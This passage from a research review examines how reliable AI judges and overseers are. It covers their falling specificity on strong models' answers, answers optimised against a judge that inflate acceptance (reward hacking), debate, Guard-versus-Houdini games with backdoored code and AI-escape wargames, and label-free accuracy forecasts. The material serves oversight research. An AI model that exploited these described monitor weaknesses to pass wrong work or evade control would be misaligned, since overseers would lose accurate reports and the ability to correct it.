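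Weak models often make errors that are easy to see. Asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that one of its three cases gives an odd sum, but then added the probabilities of all three and concluded that the sum is always even. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution contains no contradiction for the judge to notice. Zhou and colleagues had a model check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes and missing conclusions, and found that these flaws were rarer in answers from stronger models.

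GPT-4o was a better judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B overall, but its advantage was smallest on the hardest problems and on answers from strong models, where oversight was weakest. Filtering a strong model's mathematics answers with either judge raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points.

The main results also held with two other sets of instructions and with a larger judge, Qwen3-235B. The fall in sensitivity appeared even with a measure of difficulty that needs no reference answers. For this, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem from a small model and scored their disagreement:

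disagreement = −(sum of p × log p) / log 8,

where p is the share of the eight samples that gave a particular answer. The score is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all eight differ. If four samples give one answer, two give another and two give a third, it is 0.5. Researchers could calculate this for deployment questions too, although unanimous models can still be wrong.

The flat specificity may be limited to older judges. Zhou and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, as many newer models do. For both, specificity fell along with sensitivity as problems got harder, and it still fell as the answerers got stronger. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI verifiers, reports that general-purpose models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems.

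### Strata by difficulty and answerer

Stratifying by difficulty alone can therefore miss the variable that matters most for undetected errors. Suppose researchers score a judge on 400 answers, 100 for each combination of difficulty and answerer.

| Questions | Answerer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 54 of 60 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Easy | Strong | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
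| Hard | Weak | 15 of 20 (75%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Hard | Strong | 51 of 60 (85%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All easy | Both | 130 of 140 (93%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| All hard | Both | 66 of 80 (83%) | 64 of 120 (53%) |

The last two rows show what the researchers would see if they recorded only difficulty. Specificity is 53% for both easy and hard questions, so it would appear stable.

Suppose the strong model answers 100 hard deployment questions and gets 60 right. Using the "all hard" row, the researchers would expect the judge to accept about 50 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, a precision of 73%. The judge actually accepts 51 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, so its precision is 61% and it misses 70% more errors than predicted. The row for hard questions and the strong answerer gives the correct figures.

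Recording the answerer is easy because people generally know which model they are using, but collecting enough of its errors is difficult. The table has only 40 wrong answers from the strong model on hard questions, so the 20% specificity has a standard error of about 6 points. A new model may also be stronger than any in the testbed, in which case no row applies to it.

Adjusting the passing score can remove much of the problem, but only for judges that give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested 19 reward models, which score answers for use in training. With a fixed passing score, wrong answers from the stronger answerer passed more often. When the researchers reset the passing score for each answerer so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. This suggests that strong models' answers score higher whether or not they are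 right. But resetting the passing score for a new model requires a set of its answers already known to be correct.

Error rates can also vary within a stratum. In the same paper, an AI judge of software repairs was more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones. The error in forecasts of the system's performance fell from 5.35 to 2.74 points when each problem had its own error rates instead of a shared pair.

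### Questions the judge can't answer

If nobody can answer a deployment question, the judge presumably can't either. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *No Free Labels*. They collected 1,200 answers by six models to 200 questions, mostly on business and finance, and had three analysts mark each answer using a reference answer written or corrected by people. They discarded the 13% of cases without a clear majority verdict. Five of the models then judged the remaining answers, and the researchers separated the questions each judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

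They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance from how often each side accepts.

| Judge | Reference answer given | Kappa, judge had answered correctly | Kappa, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.52 | 0.24 |
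| GPT-4o | Human | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Without a human reference, both judges agreed poorly with the analysts on questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly. A human reference nearly eliminated the gap in agreement between those questions and the ones they had answered correctly. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached an overall agreement of 0.63 with human references, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. Yi 1.5 34B didn't show the gap because it agreed poorly on both kinds of question.

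Using a judge's own answer as the reference can make its judgments worse. In a second task, judges chose between a correct answer and a wrong one. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly. On the others, it scored 0.14 with its own answer as the reference and 0.28 with no reference. The two lower scores are very uncertain, but they don't suggest that writing a reference helps a judge that doesn't know the answer.

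GPT-4o's overall kappa without references was 0.48, slightly higher than its kappa on either group of questions alone. This can happen because overall kappa also rises when a judge tells easy questions from hard ones. A judge that accepted every answer to easy questions and rejected every answer to hard ones would have a kappa of 0 within each group and would be useless for deciding between answers to the same hard question. Its overall kappa could still be high if most answers to the easy questions were right and most answers to the hard ones were wrong.

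Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest using the right-hand column of the table, rather than the overall figure, to predict how a judge would do on questions nobody can answer. Reweighting can't produce this prediction for ordinary deployment questions, because checking whether the judge's own answer is right requires the missing reference answer. The right-hand column may still be too optimistic, because it comes from questions that experts could answer.

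### A 2026 judge without the answer key

Krumdick and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer judges can probably answer many of the questions those models got wrong. But even a strong judge has trouble when it lacks the information to check an answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on research about perovskite solar cells. They used a database of 45,441 experimental devices to compute the answers to 755 questions, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way.

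Six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, answered every question. One had no access to the literature, four could search it in different ways, and one could also query the database with SQL. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

| What Claude Opus 5.5 saw besides question and answer | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | 2.3% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
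| The passages and query results the system had used | 33.2% | 8.9% | 86.1% |
| Nothing | 30.7% | 11.1% | 84.9% |

Without the reference answer, the judge's accuracy was 84.9%. Because most answers were wrong and the judge rejected most answers, accepting the same share at random would have given an accuracy of about 66%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.557, and only about 61% of the accepted answers were correct. Showing the judge the retrieved passages hardly helped, because eight passages can't establish a median that depends on hundreds of papers. On questions about trends or comparisons between materials, its verdicts without the reference answer were close to chance.

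The judge's error rate again depended on the answerer. The SQL system was the most accurate, with 52.6% of its answers correct. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the SQL system's wrong answers, but only 6% to 11% of those from the text-based systems. The judge's average error rates would predict a precision of 87% on the SQL system, but the actual precision was about 67%.

All six systems used the same model, so the SQL system's advantage came from its tools. Its errors included calculating a mean instead of a median and counting the wrong materials, and neither can be detected from a finished sentence with a plausible number. Even when the judge could see the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong SQL answers and rejected 24.2% of the correct ones. These errors almost cancelled out, so the judge accepted 52.2% of the system's answers when 52.6% were correct, and would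 have seemed nearly perfect to someone comparing only those totals.

Strong answerers aren't always the hardest to judge. Without reference answers, the small judge Qwen3-14B accepted 53.9% of the wrong SQL answers but 67.9% of the wrong answers from the system with no access to the literature. Qwen3-14B ranked that system first, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Han and colleagues' results therefore support measuring a judge separately on each answerer, but they don't support a general rule that specificity falls as the answerer's accuracy rises.

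In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot false citations, the source of an error also affected how often newer judges caught it. Two judges caught 72% to 73% of the false citations that GPT-5.1 wrote, but 87% to 94% of those that researchers made by altering entries. GPT-5.1's false citations were also the hardest kind for GPT-5.1 itself to catch. A testbed with artificial errors may therefore overstate how many of a model's real errors a judge will catch.

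### Answers optimised against the judge

In the experiments described so far, the answering models had not adapted to the judge. When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the training rewards any wrong answer that the judge accepts. The judge's specificity before training may then be a poor predictor of its specificity afterwards.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) tested this using Qwen3-4B and school mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each training problem and judged them itself without a reference answer. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou used reference answers only to check the result on 1,319 separate problems.

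After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In the run with the smallest effect, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while the share of correct answers it accepted stayed at about 96%. About 21% of the accepted answers were then correct, barely more than the 20% of all the model's answers. Correcting the 94% acceptance rate with the error rates from before training would give an estimated accuracy of about 92%. A control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones showed no such inflation.

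Other judges accepted more of the wrong answers too. Gemma-3-12B's share rose from 76% to 92%, and the larger Qwen3-14B's rose from 57% to 77%. Requiring judges from three model families to agree helped only partly, as they still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

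How far the acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy depends on how many errors the model makes:

share accepted − accuracy = share wrong × false acceptance rate − share correct × false rejection rate.

The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. In the experiment above, about 80% of the answers were wrong and the gap reached 73.5 points. When the model could reason step by step, only about 16% were wrong, and the gap after training was 8.6 points. A developer who checked a trained model on questions it mostly got right would therefore find a small gap, even if the gap could be very large on questions the model mostly got wrong.

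This can happen without training. Chenyu Zhou also had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and kept the one its judge preferred. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate was 20 percentage points with one program per problem, and 59 when the judge chose among 16. The chosen programs passed their tests 29% of the time, up from only 27%. Generating many answers to an unsolved question and looking only at those a judge accepts is the same kind of selection, so the judge's accuracy on single, unselected answers doesn't apply to the accepted ones.

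On a sample of 128 school problems, the judge still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers when it was instructed to recompute the solution. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Because it then accepted only answers that matched its own, it could accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, and it solved 97% of the problems correctly.

This protection depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. On very hard questions, a judge that relies on its own solution may also reject correct answers, as GPT-4o did with the coloured balls.

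The effect doesn't always occur. When Chenyu Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two. The experiments used small open models, so the size of the effect may differ for leading models.

### Adding a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used more recent models to test whether adding a critic helps the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a critic using the same model as the proposer agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons before the judge decided. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

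The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic had no hidden text to quote. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked for itself, proposer only | Judge checked for itself, debate |
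|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first Qwen pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points but was still statistically significant. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as they did without debate. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that matters most when strong models make mistakes that are hard to spot.

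In the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. In the two that failed, the critic was no better or only 0.7 points better. The successful judges also checked the critic's claims, for example by working through a supposed counterexample. The others often just summarised what the critic said, and they did less checking of their own once a critic was present. The last two columns of the table show how often this checking appeared in the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed.

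The debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two that failed, so this advantage wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed. A single opening statement from each side worked as well as a longer debate with rebuttals, and the judge reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability could account for some of the difference.

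In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. So to predict how well debate would work on harder questions, researchers would need to know how accurate the critic is on them, and measuring that again requires reference answers. They could at least read the transcripts to see whether the judge still checks the critic's claims.

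## Tests of forecasting oversight at higher difficulty or capability

Researchers can test a forecasting method by measuring an overseer's accuracy on easier questions, predicting its accuracy on harder ones, and only then scoring the harder ones against answers they had set aside. They can test forecasts about capability the same way, by measuring how well overseers handle weaker models, predicting how well they will handle a stronger one, and checking the prediction.

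In the earlier example, an overseer scored 92% on easy questions, 78% on medium ones and 60% on hard ones. If researchers fit the same two kinds of curve to only the easy and medium figures, the plain logistic curve predicts 52% on hard questions and the curve with a 50% floor predicts 62%. The second prediction is closer, but the measured 60% is too imprecise to reject either curve. A useful test needs many items at the held-out level and preferably several overseers. Researchers should also forecast sensitivity and specificity separately, since Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges' sensitivity fell with difficulty while their specificity mostly showed no clear trend.

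The main limitation of the design is that the held-out questions still have reference answers. Whatever made it possible for someone to answer them may also have helped the overseer. A method could forecast accuracy well from school problems to competition problems, and from those to doctoral examinations, and still fail on open research questions. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that can't predict accuracy on the next level of answerable questions is unlikely to do better on harder questions without reference answers.

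### Rating overseers and the models they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to forecast how oversight changes as the overseen model gets stronger. They had up to 14 language models play each of four games, in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. Every model played both roles and received a separate rating for each. The ratings use the Elo formula from chess:

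chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and with a 400-point deficit it wins 9% of the time.

They then related these ratings to each model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once there is nothing left to gain. Results from a simple counting game showed all three phases. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified including the flat parts.

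| Game | Guard's task | Guard's rating as capability rises | Houdini's rating as capability rises | Predicted success, 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden enemy among them | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge picks the right side | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
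| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column gives the predicted chance of successful oversight when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general capability. Oversight happens in stages, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The prediction assumes the most favourable number of stages. Every stage has to succeed, so two independent stages with a 70% chance each would give 49%. Debate's 51.7% is close to the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random, though it is much higher than the other figures.

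These are projections, and the study could not have tested them with any pair of its models. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. Even with the weakest Guard, a 400-point gap would require a Houdini rated 1,503, which is 126 points above the strongest model tested.

Small changes in the assumed line matter a lot at that distance. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini start with equal game ratings, and the Houdini's rating rises by one point for every point of general capability. After 400 points, the Guard's chance of winning in a single stage drops from 50% to 9%. If the Houdini's gains level off halfway, it drops only to 24%. Engels and colleagues assumed no levelling off in their projections, and results from the tested models can't establish whether it would occur.

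Researchers could test forecasting within the existing data by fitting the lines to the nine models rated below 1,250 and predicting the results of the other five. Much stronger models have also appeared since the experiments in early 2025, so researchers could now play the games across the full gap.

The win rates are also hard to translate into an overseer's accuracy. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini wins only if its altered program works as intended and the Guard doesn't flag it, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose. The game therefore rewards rejecting backdoored programs without penalizing the rejection of good ones. More capable Houdinis won more often because they produced more working backdoors, and Engels and colleagues found that those backdoors were no better hidden. Once models can nearly always write a working backdoor, they can't raise their win rates much further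 this way, so the fitted line is of little use for predicting later win rates.

General capability may not predict oversight skill in other tasks either. Across nine models, *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no detectable relation between a model's capability and how far its monitoring fell short of the best possible, but a sample that small could reveal only a large effect.

### Training on easy tasks and judging hard ones

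Some older studies trained a judge on tasks that people can check and tested it on tasks that are harder to check. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, did this with reward models, which they trained to pick the better of two responses to an instruction. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets. In some pairs the two sets differed in difficulty, and in others they differed in subject, format or the kind of mistake in the responses. They hoped these pairs could serve as a proxy for the step from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

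Training often transferred well to harder or unrelated questions. After training on easy visual puzzles, a 30-billion-parameter model picked the right answer to much harder ones 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After training on Python programming, it scored 84% on US history. But after training on easy programming problems, it judged hard ones slightly less accurately than a simple rule that picked whichever response was more predictable as text. None of the other training methods tested on these problems beat the rule either.

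The worst failures came from test sets that Clymer and colleagues designed to expose shortcuts. A reward model trained on visual puzzles chose correctly on only 13% of questions from a test of human-like reasoning errors. A model trained directly on such questions scored 100%, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of ability. Across all 69 pairs of training and test sets, the main reward model made the same choice as the predictable-text rule 70% of the time but chose the right response only 66% of the time.

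The good results are harder to interpret if correct answers usually read like ordinary text, because a judge can then succeed on easy and hard questions alike by favoring such answers, without checking anything. The correct answer to an unsolved question might be surprising, and the same habit would then lead the judge to reject it.

High accuracy on familiar tasks was also a poor guide to which training method would transfer best. On the 15 hardest pairs, standard fine-tuning averaged 94% when trained and tested on the same kind of task, while a method that reads the model's internal activity averaged 86%. When tested on a different kind of task, the second method improved on the predictable-text rule by three times as much as fine-tuning did.

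Clymer and colleagues did find one forecast that worked. Models of different sizes tended to succeed and fail on the same pairs among the 69, with a correlation of 0.95 between the 13-billion and 30-billion-parameter models and 0.74 between the 3-billion and 30-billion ones. A small model's failures could therefore help predict where a larger one will fail, at least within a tenfold range of sizes and on questions with known answers.

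Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, reported more encouraging results in mathematics. They trained reward models on MATH competition problems from levels 1 to 3 and used the models to choose among solutions to problems from all five levels. With 1,024 solutions per problem, their 34-billion-parameter system got 52.5% of the test problems right. A majority vote among 256 solutions got 43% to 46%, though part of the gap may come from the larger number of solutions. The reward models also helped on levels 4 and 5.

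However, choosing among solutions is an easier test than accepting or rejecting one. Suppose a reward model gives correct solutions to easy problems a score of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6, and the pass mark is 0.75. On hard problems it gives correct solutions 0.95 and wrong ones 0.8. It still picks a correct solution whenever there is one, but wrong solutions now pass too, so specificity has fallen from 100% to zero. Sun and colleagues measured the improvement from choosing, so their result doesn't show that a reward model's error rates carry over to harder problems. Choosing also helps only if at least one solution is correct, and for an unsolved problem there may be none.

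The distance between training and test difficulty probably also matters. Kordi and colleagues split each of their datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring levels and weakened as the gap grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but the result is a reason to distrust a forecast that skips several levels. The difficulty scores, which Kordi and colleagues computed from older models' results, also predicted which levels newer models would find harder, as the accuracy of Qwen3 models fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest.

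Judges with similar accuracy on familiar material can differ widely on other material, even when difficulty isn't what changes. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested judges that check translations of text into formal logic. Three of them were almost equally good on the kind of material used in training, with a 96% chance of ranking a random correct translation above a random wrong one. On FOLIO, a dataset written in a different style, their scores were 83%, 67% and 60%. The judges ranked in the same order both times, but nothing in the first set of scores suggested that the gaps would be so large.

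### Predicting accuracy without labels

Machine-learning researchers have worked for years on a closely related problem, how to predict a model's accuracy on new inputs without the correct answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one method, called average thresholded confidence.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of labelled cases. Researchers find the confidence level that the model exceeds on 80% of those cases, say 0.7. They then run the model on the new cases. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 65% of them, they predict an accuracy of 65%. The method only requires that the share of cases above the threshold keeps matching the share the model gets right, even if the cases themselves differ.

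Garg and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known answers and used the answers only to score its predictions. They compared it with several other methods, including one that trains two copies of a model and uses how often they disagree as an estimate of the error rate.

| New data | Average error, thresholded confidence | Average error, disagreement of two copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes in the images | 0.8 points | 6.2 points |
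| Amazon reviews | 1.6 points | 17.9 points |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 4.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 11.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 18.3 points | 29.6 points |

The last two rows are the most relevant here because the categories stayed the same but the new images showed kinds of animal or object that were missing from training. Similarly, a deployment question might belong to a familiar subject but be of a kind that no testbed contains. Thresholded confidence remained the best method, but its error of 11 to 18 points would be large for an overseer whose accuracy might be anywhere between 50% and 80%.

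Garg and colleagues also describe how the method can fail under a change that resembles a rise in difficulty. In a simple mathematical model, they removed the clearest cases from the new data, leaving those closer to the dividing line, and the method overestimated accuracy.

No refinement can remove this problem entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine a model's accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption fixes how correct answers relate to inputs there. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift. For example, the two medical practices described earlier led to very different predictions of the same overseer's precision, and unlabelled answers can't show which practice rests on the right assumption.

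To apply thresholded confidence to an overseer, one would count its confident verdicts. This works only if the overseer's confidence falls when its accuracy does. In the 2025 experiment with online research, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after 20 minutes of checking, so the count could have risen while their errors remained.

### Agreement between judges

Another label-free method uses agreement between many models. It builds on an earlier finding called accuracy on the line. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on old data against their accuracy on new data, using a scale based on the bell curve for both axes, the points often lie close to a straight line. The line would make it easy to predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data, but drawing it requires labels for the new data.

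Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, showed how to predict neural networks' accuracy on new data without labelling it. They measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer on the old data and on the new data. When the models' accuracies on the new data, plotted against their accuracies on the old, lay on a line, the agreement rates lay on nearly the same line. Researchers can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old.

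Their figures for CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of a standard image dataset, illustrate the method. On the bell-curve scale, an accuracy of 95% becomes 1.645. The agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226, so the prediction is 0.839 × 1.645 − 0.226 = 1.154, which converts back to 88%. The line for true accuracy gives 84%. CIFAR-10.2 was one of the less accurate cases. A refined version of the method had an average error of 3.9 points on it and about 2 points or less on the seven other datasets where the line held.

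Scattered agreement rates, which researchers can see without any labels, are also a warning not to trust the method's prediction. On images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, and the prediction was off by 5.5 points on average.

But the warning can miss some failures. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets, some of which contained a misleading cue. In one, most cats appeared indoors and most dogs outdoors. When the test set weakened that pattern, accuracy followed a curve instead of a line, and accuracy predictions based on agreement between models were systematically too high. A likely reason is that models relying on the same cue make the same mistakes, so they agree even when they are wrong.

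Models with a common origin are especially prone to this. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same data in different orders, agreed almost as often on new data as on old even though their accuracy dropped. The agreement and accuracy lines matched again when each copy started with a different random final layer or, on language tasks, when the fine-tuned models came from different pretrained models. AI judges usually have no such layer to randomise, so researchers would have to use different models.

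In principle, agreement between judges could serve the same purpose for oversight. If two judges are each right on a fraction a of yes-or-no verdicts and their errors are independent, then

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Judges agree on 82% of answers when they are right 90% of the time, but on only 52% when they are right 60% of the time. Such a fall in agreement would reveal the loss of accuracy without reference answers.

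Shared errors can hide the loss of accuracy completely. Suppose that on hard questions, both judges make the same error on 30% of the answers. On the other 70%, each judge is right 86% of the time and their errors are independent. Each is then right on 60% of all the answers, but they agree on 83%. Someone who used the formula would conclude that both judges were still about 91% accurate.

The earlier evidence that leading AI judges share many of their errors gives good reason to expect such overlap. Some oversight methods are also vulnerable to shared errors by design. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work through their differences before a weaker judge decides. The paper's analysis assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree, so an error they share would almost always be accepted.

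Disagreement is more dependable evidence. When two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed 100% minus half their disagreement rate. This limit holds at any difficulty, whether or not the judges' errors are independent, but their actual accuracy can be much lower. In the example with shared errors, the judges disagree on 17% of the answers, so the limit is about 91%, while their actual average accuracy is 60%.

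## Field cases in which the answers were checked afterwards

Every forecasting test described so far used questions whose answers somebody already had. Researchers can also run an overseer on questions that nobody has answered, then ask experts whether it was right. Few projects have done this, because it takes expert time and many of the answers can't be settled.

### Unsolved questions from Stack Exchange

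For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each had gone unanswered for at least two years despite many views and votes. About 70% came from the sites for mathematics and theoretical computer science, and the rest ranged from physics to identifying half-remembered science fiction stories. AI models answered the questions, and an AI overseer, which the researchers call a validator, accepted or rejected each answer.

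The main validator used OpenAI's model o3 in three stages. The model first guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question. It then looked for factual and logical errors, and finally judged whether the answer was correct and complete. It made each check three times, and a single negative verdict was enough to reject the answer. Nie and colleagues wanted a strict validator because experts would have to read whatever it accepted.

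They couldn't score it on unsolved questions, so they used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, leaving out multiple-choice items. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 22 | 42 | 64 |
| Answer is wrong | 49 | 383 | 432 |
| Total | 71 | 425 | 496 |

Sensitivity was therefore 34%, specificity 89% and precision 31%, with a base rate of 13%. Accuracy was 82%, lower than the 87% that rejecting every answer would have scored. Simply asking o3 whether each answer was right gave a precision of 21%. The most precise validator, which required two models to accept an answer, reached 40%.

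Nie and colleagues also tried their validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers and otherwise met the same criteria. The validators were about as accurate as on the exam, and Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that they transfer. But with only 30 answers, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 7 points, and at a base rate of 13% only about four of the answers would be correct, which is far too few to measure sensitivity. The 30 questions may also be easier than those without accepted answers, since someone had been able to answer each of them.

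Eight models then answered the 500 unsolved questions, giving 4,000 answers. The validator accepted 193 of them, which covered 144 questions. The share it accepted ranged from none of GPT-4o's answers to 15% of o3-pro's. By September 2025, experts and some of the people who had asked the questions had checked accepted answers to 91 of the 144. They found a correct answer to 10 of those questions, or 11%. Of the 106 answers they checked, 11 were correct. At the exam's precision of 31%, about 28 of the 91 questions would have had a correct answer.

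### Why precision fell

A lower base rate, lower sensitivity or lower specificity could alone reduce precision from 31% to 11%. Each middle row of the table changes one of these figures by just enough to cause that drop.

| | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 13% | 34% | 89% | 14% | 31% |
| Only base rate changes | 4% | 34% | 89% | 12% | 11% |
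| Only sensitivity changes | 13% | 9% | 89% | 11% | 11% |
| Only specificity changes | 13% | 34% | 59% | 40% | 11% |
| Unsolved questions | unknown | unknown | unknown | 4.8% | about 11% |

The acceptance rates rule out the drop in specificity. With that drop, the validator would have accepted about 40% of answers, but it never accepted more than 15% from any model.

The other two explanations don't fit by themselves either, because both predict that the validator would accept 11% or 12% of answers. It accepted 4.8%, less than the 11.3% of wrong answers it accepted on the exam. Specificity must therefore have risen, unless more than half of the 4,000 answers were correct. If 11% of the accepted answers were correct, specificity was about 95%.

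That leaves the base rate and sensitivity, and the data determine only their product, about 0.5%. The model answers might have been right 1.5% of the time with sensitivity unchanged at 34%, or 13% of the time with sensitivity of only 4%. Intermediate values with the same product fit equally well.

A lower base rate is probably most of the explanation, because the selection process favoured questions that models get wrong. An AI filter removed questions if it rated GPT-4o's attempt as likely to be correct, and the human reviewers could see three other models' attempts when choosing what to keep. In a small side study, reviewers judged four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions, including the answers that the validator had rejected. Only one of the 100 answers was correct. The validator accepted that one and two of the 99 wrong ones. These results support a low base rate and a high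 specificity, but a single correct answer provides almost no information about sensitivity.

Researchers could have seen from the acceptance rate alone that the exam figures didn't carry over. Putting the 4.8% acceptance rate into the Rogan-Gladen formula with the exam's sensitivity and specificity gives a base rate of −28%, which is impossible. This check worked only because the validator had become stricter about wrong answers. If it had become more lenient, the formula would have returned a plausible base rate that was too high.

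A change in the answering models doesn't explain the fall. Four of the five models that supplied the exam answers also answered the unsolved questions. The validator accepted 5% of their answers to the unsolved questions, and 6 of the 52 that experts checked were correct, or about 12%. It accepted 15% of the answers from o3-pro, which had not supplied exam answers, and only 4 of the 46 checked were correct. Specificity on o3-pro was therefore at most about 86%, compared with roughly 97% on the other seven models together. As in the earlier experiments with AI judges, the figure depended heavily on the source of the answers.

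### How firm the 11% is

The experts didn't check a random sample. Nie and colleagues warn that the selection leans towards wrong answers, because proving an answer wrong is easier than proving it right. Precision could in principle be anywhere from 7%, if none of the 53 unchecked questions has a correct answer, to 44%, if all do. To match the exam's 31%, about 35 of the 53 would need a correct answer, or two in three, compared with one in nine among the checked questions. Selection may explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it.

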